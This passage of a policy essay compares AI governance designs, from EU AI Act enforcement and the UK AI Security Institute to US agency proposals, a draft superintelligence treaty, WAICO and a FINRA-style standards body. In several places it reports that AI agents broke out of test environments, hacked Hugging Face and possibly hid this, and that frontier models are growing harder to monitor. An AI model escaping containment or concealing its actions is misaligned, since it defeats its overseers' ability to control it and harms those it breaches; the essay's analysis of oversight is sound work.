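Many campaigners support this reasoning. In September a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Senate leaders. It asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

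One reason to have technical experts work separately from the regulator is that developers may show more to scientists who cannot fine them. Another is that if the experts publish their findings, outsiders can see whether the regulator followed them. However, experts who work apart from the regulator may study questions it does not need answered. The EU has tried to get the benefits of both separate and in-house experts.

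### From a qualified alert to a fine

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts general-purpose models under the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. Under Article 55, these developers must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

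Article 68 adds a scientific panel of independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, it advises the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, on which models belong in the top class and on how to evaluate them. It can also raise an alarm, for example if its members suspect that one company's AI agents break out of their test environments and hide the fact.

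Under Article 90 the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a notice that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to.

If the Commission does investigate, it would probably start by asking the company for information. Article 91 lets it demand the company's safety documentation, and any other information it needs to check compliance, by a set date. If the panel needs information for its own work, it can ask the Commission to demand it, but the panel has to justify the request and the Commission can refuse.

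Written answers may not be enough to establish whether the agents escape. Article 92 therefore allows the AI Office, after consulting the Board, to evaluate the model if the company's answers were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts, including some from the panel, to do the testing.

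Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can also ask for measures to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. What the Act calls requests are in practice orders, because under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access to the model. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

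The panel's independent experts can put a reasoned concern on record, which makes it more awkward for the Commission to claim later that it did not know. They cannot compel a company to answer, test a model on their own authority, choose the remedy or oblige the Commission to open a case. The AI Office's evaluators do have powers, but they work for the Commission, which makes the decision.

### The EU panel's first six months

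The European Commission called for candidates for its AI Scientific Panel in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It appointed 60 people a year later, on 1 June 2026, two months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). On the same day it appointed an Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society can give their views.

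Most panel members are academics, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Article 68 requires them to be independent of any AI provider, a stricter rule than the UN's, which lets employees of AI companies serve if they disclose their interests. The European Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest. The members nominated their own chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. But the Commission selects members for renewable 24-month terms, so an expert who wants a second term has some reason not to embarrass the Commission.

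The panel's first real work came from the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models also broke out of test environments. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

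The Commission's account of this work mentions no qualified alert. The Commission had little need for one, because the incidents had already been reported worldwide. An alert would matter more for a danger that the AI Office had missed or preferred not to pursue, but no public case has yet tested that use of the power.

By late November the AI Office had briefed the panel on its "first enforcement actions", but the actions on public record still consisted only of questions. In an open letter, three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check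 those declarations, for instance on the computing power used in training. Those checks would require staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect on 2 August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### The UK has the experts but not the powers

Britain has roughly the opposite problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but notes that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models, require evidence of safety before release, make developers report incidents, and restrict or halt deployment. Other gaps concern dangers that a check at release would miss or catch too late. The committee wants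 controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights, where nobody can recall the copies.

The committee says that AISI is not a regulator. It argues that the government, which answers to Parliament and takes advice from research institutions, must decide which risks society should accept. It also says that AISI's work so far has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that both need protecting. This is a practical reason to keep the institute separate from whoever enforces the rules. If its testers became inspectors, companies might show them only what the law required, and some researchers might prefer to work elsewhere. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. *Human rights committee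 calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the entire AI supply chain.

The government has moved some way towards the MPs' position. In April the minister for AI said in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use and that AISI's role was to supply evidence. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons committee that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions".

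Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee's report. The closest the government has come to answering this one so far was on 30 November, when MPs questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee that wrote the report, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham announced four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' safety work, and keeping AI a force for good. The verifiers might work inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with this, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

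The prime minister also quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It gave its finding and its degree of confidence, and the prime minister published the finding and took responsibility for the response, which is how a separate technical arm is supposed to work. But none of the four principles specifies who could order a developer to stop.

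### Three American designs

In the United States, CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that NIST's job is to build consensus on technical standards, not to regulate. The American proposals differ mainly in what they would add to NIST.

OpenAI's proposal would add the least. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's June executive order, proposes making CAISI permanent by law and giving it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another Cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer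 would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide for itself how to proceed. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine large developers and measure, among other things, how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI.

OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", but its design leaves each release decision with the lab concerned. The company argues that publicity, reporting duties and penalties for breaking them would hold developers to account, and that better information would help Congress decide whether to do more. Publishing the findings would be a real improvement on this summer's secrecy. But a developer that disagreed with CAISI could publish its reasons and release the model anyway, which is the gap that worries British MPs. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state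 laws on the same risks, while the coalition behind the ARI letter wants states to stay free to go further.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises the proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for AI, a federal agency with power from its first day to block a model's release. The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the AI agency would likewise review evidence before allowing a release. The comparison is weaker when it comes to testing, because engineers broadly agree on how to test a wing, but nobody yet has a comparable test for whether an AI agent will hide what it is doing.

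Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, proposes a new agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He suggests five members, arguing that a group deliberates better than a single head and brings in more perspectives. The commission could investigate, require regular reports from companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might generally have to weigh costs against benefits when making rules, and courts could review both its rules and its penalties. Sunstein is unsure whether it should license models or whether AI companies should fund it, and he calls the whole proposal tentative. He assigns fact-finding to the commission itself rather than to a separate technical arm, although CAISI could serve as one.

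Sunstein's main difficulty is constitutional. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without a cause such as neglect of duty. Congress later built many agencies on that principle. Sunstein writes that the Court has now thrown the idea of independent agencies onto the "constitutional garbage heap", with an exception for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make an AI commission independent. Instead, the president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically.

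### The designs side by side

The table compares the five arrangements. Where the American proposals leave appointment and removal open, it gives the usual federal practice.

| Design | Who tests | Who decides | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office staff or experts appointed by the Commission; the panel advises | European Commission | The Commission selects the panel and staffs the AI Office | The Commission can decline to renew panel members; the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission |
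| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | AISI | UK government | Ministers oversee AISI | Ministers, whom the Commons can vote out |
| Sunstein's commission | The commission's own investigators | Its five members | President, with the Senate's consent | President, restrained at most by a promise |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Testers outside the company | The agency | President, with the Senate's consent, as at the FAA | President |
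| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI and assessors it certifies | The developer | The executive branch; the director reports to a Cabinet-level official | The executive branch |

The Fable 5 case shows how these plans would differ in practice. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have evaluated the safeguards before the launch on 9 June, and Anthropic would have had to publish the findings and its response. When Amazon reported its jailbreak two days later, CAISI could have recommended a fix, but Anthropic would have decided what to do. Amodei's agency could have refused permission to launch, and would have had to take responsibility if it granted permission. Sunstein's commission could have issued an emergency order, probably subject to review by a judge. The EU would have sent questions, and might still have been reviewing the answers when Anthropic finished its new filter. None of the American plans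 would by itself have prevented the Commerce Department's letter, because the letter relied on export-control law. Unless Congress also narrowed that power, a president who disliked the regulator's decision could use it to bypass the regulator.

### Is a regulator too slow?

The EU's record so far gives this objection some support. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face by July, the Commission's powers began on 2 August, and the panel's special meeting took place on 9 October. Seven weeks later, the public record still showed only requests for information. The UN panel, which has no powers, had published its analysis of the incident in September. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

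Acting quickly also carries risks, however. The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 in about a day, and the government's own testers later judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Emergency powers like those Sunstein proposes would let a regulator impose a restriction before testing, but the restriction would need to lapse unless the evidence supported it.

Under OpenAI's proposal, if CAISI fails to finish an evaluation by a deadline set in law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. This protects companies from a regulator that stalls, but it also means that CAISI's budget affects which models are tested before release. If six developers submit models at once and CAISI has the staff to test only four in time, the other two can be released untested. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the policy body weighs a dangerous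 release against a needless delay. If the rule instead held back every untested model, officials could block a model by doing nothing. A more sensible rule would let the regulator extend the deadline once if it published its reasons.

### Can a regulator know enough?

A unit of 36 people cannot look closely at every frontier model, and the companies it oversees can usually pay better. But a government can recruit people whose work developers take seriously, as AISI has, and the EU's panel brings in 60 experts who would be unlikely to become full-time officials. Access looks like the harder problem, because a skilled tester who sees only what a company volunteers may miss more than an average tester with the legal right to see everything.

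OpenAI would build CAISI's expertise before making evaluations compulsory. This order is reasonable because a regulator that demands models it cannot evaluate only causes delay. But nobody has to say when CAISI is ready, so an administration that preferred voluntary testing could underfund it and then cite its lack of capacity as a reason to wait. Congress could fix this by setting a date for compulsory evaluations to begin and giving CAISI enough money to meet it.

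Regulation that demands expertise also favours companies that already have it. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to complete a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. OpenAI and other supporters reply that the rules would apply only to the most capable systems. This protects a small firm only until it builds a frontier model, when the established companies would have the most to gain from delaying it.

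### Can a regulator resist the government of the day?

This is the most serious of the three objections, at least in the United States. A president who can fire a regulator's members can use the regulator to punish a company he dislikes, as some suspect happened to Anthropic in June. He can also tell it to do nothing. According to Uuk, Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax", and a commission whose members he could fire at will would be unlikely to order much. Having five members would not protect the commission much if he could replace them all.

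The European Commission is harder for any one national leader to control, but it has political aims of its own. It is questioning two American companies about their safety failures while seeking a global AI agreement that would need US support. That gives it a motive to be lenient with the companies, though nothing on record shows that it has been.

A separate technical arm offers some protection here, but how much depends mostly on whether its assessments are published. In June the public learned what CAISI thought of Fable's safeguards only after the ban had ended, and learned it from Anthropic. If CAISI had been required to publish its assessment before the order, officials could still have banned the model, but they would have had to explain why they disagreed with their own experts. A government can always underfund or replace its technical body, but that takes longer than ignoring a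 confidential memo, and more people notice.

No national design fully solves the problem of developers based abroad. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, which the Commons committee describes as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. A British or European regulator can keep a model off its own market, but that power does little to control a model that an American or Chinese laboratory has not yet released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in this category, because OpenAI was still evaluating them.

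## A treaty organisation whose technical body can decide

A national regulator has little control over a model trained abroad. A treaty could put developers in every country under the same limits, but diplomats might need months or years to agree on each change. Some people therefore want the treaty organisation's experts to change the limits first and let governments object afterwards.

### The case for letting experts act first

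The most detailed design of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It argues that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that governments should halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

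A halt needs limits that apply before a model exists, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do until someone has trained it. The draft therefore limits how much computation a developer may use in training, which inspectors can measure in advance. But computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A single invention can have a larger effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of such progress. After another invention like that, a limit that looked safe could be too high a month later, and an annual conference of states would be too slow to lower it.

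Acting early also makes sense when a mistaken restriction is easy to reverse and a missed danger is not. Suppose again that letting a dangerous system through would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, so that a policy body should block anything with a risk above 1%. If a 30-day halt does only a tenth as much harm as that delay, and 30 days is long enough to find out whether the danger is real, the threshold falls to 0.1/99.1, or about 0.1%. Experts could then justify a brief halt on evidence much too weak for a lasting ban. This argument applies only to the gravest risks. If the worst outcome is a faulty product that the developer can withdraw and fix, there is little reason to let experts act before governments have discussed it.

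### Two bodies and a veto

Article III of the draft creates two bodies, the Coalition Technical Body and the Executive Council. The Technical Body tracks AI chips, checks what data centres use them for, decides which research is too dangerous and keeps a list of approved training techniques. A Director-General runs it for a four-year term, renewable once. The Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, appoints and can recall the Director-General. It also sets overall policy and adopts the budget, which its members fund.

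The Council can act on its own initiative only if its members agree unanimously, but the Technical Body's decisions stand unless a Council member vetoes them. According to the notes to Article III, this lets the Technical Body decide quickly while leaving either government able to block its decisions.

In an emergency, when waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. It is unclear whether one member could end the change sooner. The draft's general veto over technical decisions suggests so, but the emergency clause could also be read as guaranteeing the full 30 days.

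The Technical Body makes policy decisions as well as technical assessments, because setting a limit means judging how much danger is acceptable. Governments keep some control through the veto and the power of recall.

### The limits and how inspectors check them

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the EU regulates such models rather than banning them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using them, but could not train any existing model further with more than 10²³ operations.

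To enforce this, governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, 16 chips take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster is of limited use to anyone trying to cheat.

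A developer planning a run in the middle band must give the Technical Body its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present, must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse. If monitoring later reveals worrying abilities, the Technical Body can order a pause.

### A hypothetical run

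Suppose a laboratory in a member state plans a run of 5 × 10²³ operations, which would take 160 H100s about five weeks. The run is half the upper limit of 10²⁴, so it is legal if both inspectors approve. Before they sign, the Technical Body discovers that an approved training technique gets about three times as much ability out of each operation as anyone had thought. The Director-General uses the emergency power to lower the upper limit to 3 × 10²³, so the run can no longer start.

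If neither government vetoes the change, the ban on the run holds for 30 days. If both then approve the new limit, it becomes permanent, and the laboratory must shrink its run or abandon it. If either withholds approval, the limit returns to 10²⁴ and the laboratory can again ask the inspectors to sign.

Suppose the laboratory's home government is one of the two Council members and vetoes the change on the third day. If the veto takes effect at once, the limit goes back to 10²⁴ and the run returns to the middle band, but the laboratory still needs both signatures. If the other government shares the experts' worry, its inspector can block the run by refusing to sign, so the home government can't use its veto to force the run through.

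So the emergency power matters most when both governments would have let the run go ahead. In that case the experts can probably delay it by 30 days at most, because two governments that want the run are unlikely to approve a limit that forbids it. The Technical Body has less independent power than its right to act first suggests. It is mainly useful for stopping a dangerous run while governments form a view.

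### What happens when a government does not answer

One determined government can stop a change whether the treaty allows a veto after the fact or requires prior consent. The two rules differ when a government has not taken a position, perhaps because its ministries disagree or because it is holding back an answer to gain something in a trade dispute. The table shows which training limit applies in each case.

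| Response of the two Council members | Prior consent | Change stands unless vetoed | 30-day emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | New limit, once both have answered | New limit at once | New limit at once, and it stays |
| One objects | Old limit | New limit until the veto | New limit until a veto, if the draft allows one, or for 30 days |
| One never answers | Old limit | New limit | New limit for 30 days, then the old one |

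When a safety measure needs prior consent, a government can block it by not responding, and never has to admit doing so. A government has to act to use a veto, so other governments can ask it why. The draft does not require it to answer, though a duty to publish reasons would add little work. The emergency rule works like a veto system for the first month and then requires prior consent, so a government can still block a measure after that by staying silent.

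Letting changes stand unless vetoed also has a drawback, since an unnecessary restriction survives if neither Council member cares enough to veto it. A country outside the Council has no veto, even if the new limit stops its only large training project.

### Other designs for a treaty organisation

Scher's group combines functions that other designers keep apart. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, distinguishes four models, each based on existing organisations:

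- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate. It would face thin science and political pressure. The UN panel now does roughly this job.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its difficulties are keeping up with fast-changing risks and persuading states to take part.
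- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer societies access to advanced AI through a public-private partnership, much as Gavi does with vaccines. But a system useful for medicine may also be useful for making weapons.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together with computing power and advanced models, as the CERN laboratory does for physics. It might struggle to get access to those models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are needed.

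The Technical Body most resembles the governance organisation but has much stronger powers. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might explore controlling inputs such as chips in the longer term, whereas Scher's draft depends on such control from the start. Ho and colleagues also expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, but allow that the major powers might share an interest in safety. Scher's draft relies on that shared interest by requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve the same training runs.

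The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has proposed a framework convention, a type of treaty in which states agree on general aims and institutions first and add detailed rules later. It would have a council, a scientific commission, an agency, a joint laboratory and an adjudication mechanism, combining much of the four models in a single treaty. A separate scientific commission would also make it easier to distinguish the experts' findings from the governments' choices. But states that sign a framework convention may never agree on the detailed rules, or may agree only after a dangerous training run has taken place.

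*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and three co-authors, also aims to prevent superintelligence. It proposes an international commission to oversee AI and a tribunal to settle disputes. Scher's draft has no tribunal. A state that suspects another of cheating must first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, the first state can turn to the Executive Council, which can demand extra monitoring, require the other state to give up chips or call for sanctions. Because the Council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any finding against itself. A tribunal could at least rule against them, although powerful states have sometimes ignored international courts.

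*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI security institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Most of these institutes already exist, so giving them new powers should be quicker than building a technical body from nothing. The treaty would let a large training run go ahead unless the institutes found a reason to stop it, whereas Scher's draft bans any run above 10²⁴ operations unless the Technical Body makes an exception. The conditional treaty therefore depends more on the quality of the tests, and on whether a national institute would order a pause that hurts its own country's companies.

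### The organisation that states have actually created

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters. In November, China became the first country to ratify the treaty, and its foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to the Xinhua article *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States.

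The treaty creates only two organs, as Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains in an article-by-article reading. The Council, made up of the member states, makes decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out. The treaty establishes no technical body, inspectorate or court, though the Council can add subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could set up a scientific committee later. WAICO's listed functions do not include approving or stopping a training run.

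Those functions are mostly about spreading AI and its benefits. They include matching countries that need AI with others that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development and coordinating national strategies and technical standards. The treaty excludes military AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape common standards or adopt Chinese ones. In Ho's typology, WAICO is mainly an access organisation with some standard-setting functions. CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, likewise cautions against treating it mainly as a body for setting norms.

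WAICO's voting rule avoids the deadlock that a veto can cause. The Council first seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision against the other eight. This means that even China could lose a vote. Magliveras worries more about the early days, because the treaty enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, and he warns that one vote in favour could then be enough. (The other member present would have to abstain, since one vote out of two is not two-thirds.)

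### Too much power in one institution

The strongest worry about Scher's draft is that it would give governments powers they could easily abuse. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside companies. States would have to ban the teaching and publication of prohibited research. The Executive Council might also be able to switch off chips remotely. An authoritarian government could use many of these powers against its critics.

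Scher and colleagues accept that the system could be misused but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal authority and transparency would reduce the danger. This reply should persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is close and controllable by its makers, but it is much weaker for someone who thinks it is far off, because the surveillance would begin now.

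The Director-General's power has tighter limits, since emergency changes expire and the Council can recall the Director-General. But recall presumably also requires consensus, so a Director-General who favoured one of the two governments could count on that government to block it. The Director-General can also authorise runs that the ban would otherwise prohibit, for uses they judge safe, such as medical technology, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption. An exemption would allow a company to carry out runs that its rivals could not, so companies would have good reason to lobby the Director-General.

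### Rule by the United States and China

Under the draft, two governments appoint the chief expert, fund the organisation, hold the vetoes and receive all the Technical Body's information unfiltered. They can also amend the treaty for all members. Other members may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council does not have to adopt their suggestions.

Scher's group argues that this reflects where power already lies, since no halt can work without both the United States and China. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also want few states to be able to block a change. If, hypothetically, each Council member had an independent 10% chance of vetoing a sound safety measure, the measure would survive 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The Council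 could admit more states without this problem if a large majority could override a veto, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections under rules it cannot block.

The two governments' rivalry is only a partial safeguard. They might agree to relax the limits for their own military projects and keep them for everyone else, and no other member could stop them.

### A treaty that binds countries without a vote

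Most countries would have no vote on the Council, and the treaty would affect them even if they stayed out. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb facilities that it credibly believed were developing superintelligence, even in a country that had no say in the treaty's limits. The member would have to publish its reasons, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

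Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Scher's group answers this kind of objection by saying that the treaty would protect everyone from extinction, that countries could gain supervised access to chips by joining, and that the Council could expand. Selected states might also take part in the Council's discussions. These are good reasons for a small country to want a halt, but they give it no control over how the halt works. WAICO's members have equal votes, but the organisation has very little power over frontier AI. Scher's draft would create an organisation with a great deal of that power but give most countries no vote in it. A workable compromise might let all members vote on sanctions and the use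 of force, where speed matters less, and leave urgent technical limits to the smaller Council.

The draft does even less for affected communities, which hold no seats. The people it invites to speak up are mostly insiders. Whistleblowers could report violations in confidence, and members would offer them asylum. Their reports would help detect cheating, but the Technical Body would not learn from them how the limits affect patients or workers.

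### No political will, and a worsening starting point

Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not willing to adopt such a treaty, and suggest reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and warn each other of major training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before the full treaty took effect. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, since advance notice of a training run could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

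Nothing in 2026 suggests that the full treaty is near. The United States opposed even the appointment of the UN's scientific panel, which has no power to give orders. Scher's group expects that to change if leaders come to understand the risk of extinction. But leaders who understand the risk might instead conclude that they must reach superintelligence first, particularly if they expect the other side to cheat.

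Waiting also makes the technical problem harder. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in four years' time would achieve what takes 81 times as many operations today. Negotiators would then have to set a much lower limit to get the same protection, which would mean monitoring smaller clusters that are easier to hide. The draft also assumes that the main danger lies in training new models, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. That assumption looks less secure now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Scher's group acknowledges that once a model can do catastrophic harm, governments must also control how people run it, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains.

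## An industry-funded standards body under government supervision

A treaty like the one Scher's group drafted could take years to negotiate. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body to start testing frontier models within months. AI companies would pay for most of it, and the US government would supervise it. The United States already regulates stockbrokers this way, through a private body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

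### The case for industry money

Testing a frontier model takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and the companies that build the models have most of both. Fortune (2026) reported that Congress approved up to $10 million in January to expand CAISI, and that a conservative think tank still considered the unit underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. AI companies could easily provide several times that amount.

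Wilf-Townsend (2026) notes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that government agencies pay civil service salaries and often take years to make a rule. A private body could pay market salaries and replace a test as soon as new models make it useless.

Neither argument quite shows that the tester has to be private, because Congress could charge AI companies a fee, give the money to a public agency and exempt the agency from the usual pay scales. The stronger argument for a private body is its distance from politicians, which matters more since June, when the Supreme Court ended the independence of most federal agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that private auditors would provide a partial buffer because no official could dismiss their leaders "by letter on a Friday evening". He still wants a federal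 agency to oversee them, so that someone accountable to elected politicians has the final say.

### How FINRA and the SEC divide the work

FINRA is a nonprofit corporation that gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Brokerage firms must join and fund it. FINRA writes the rules for brokers, and the SEC can approve, amend or veto them (Morgan, 2026, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*). FINRA also examines firms and punishes those that break the rules, using hearing officers who do much the same job as the judges inside federal agencies. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

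FINRA both finds the facts and makes binding decisions, and a public agency can overrule it. People from outside the industry hold most of the seats on its board, but FINRA asked the SEC in November to approve an industry majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). This would undo a safeguard that followed a 1996 SEC enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor.

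### The Frontier AI Standards Body

Demis Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person, within a few years. He thinks competition between companies and countries is advancing AI faster than anyone can understand it.

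Demis Hassabis's essay says the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He added in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), would hold a majority, and that industry and government would also have seats. Nobody has yet said who would appoint the independent members, which matters a good deal if the companies have a say.

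A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above thresholds on benchmarks that the Standards Body would choose and regularly update. Any organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it published the model's weights. The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research. Models below the thresholds, including most of those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

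The benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is closer to what matters than the EU's count of arithmetic operations. But thresholds that rise with the frontier create a gap. Suppose a model that scores 80 counts as Frontier-class today, but the threshold rises to 95 in 18 months. A new open-source model that scores 85 would then not be reviewed, although it would be more capable than one the body had chosen to test. Hassabis is worried about this case; he told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be present in open-source models within 18 months. The body could close the gap by setting a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability and relaxing it only when defences had improved.

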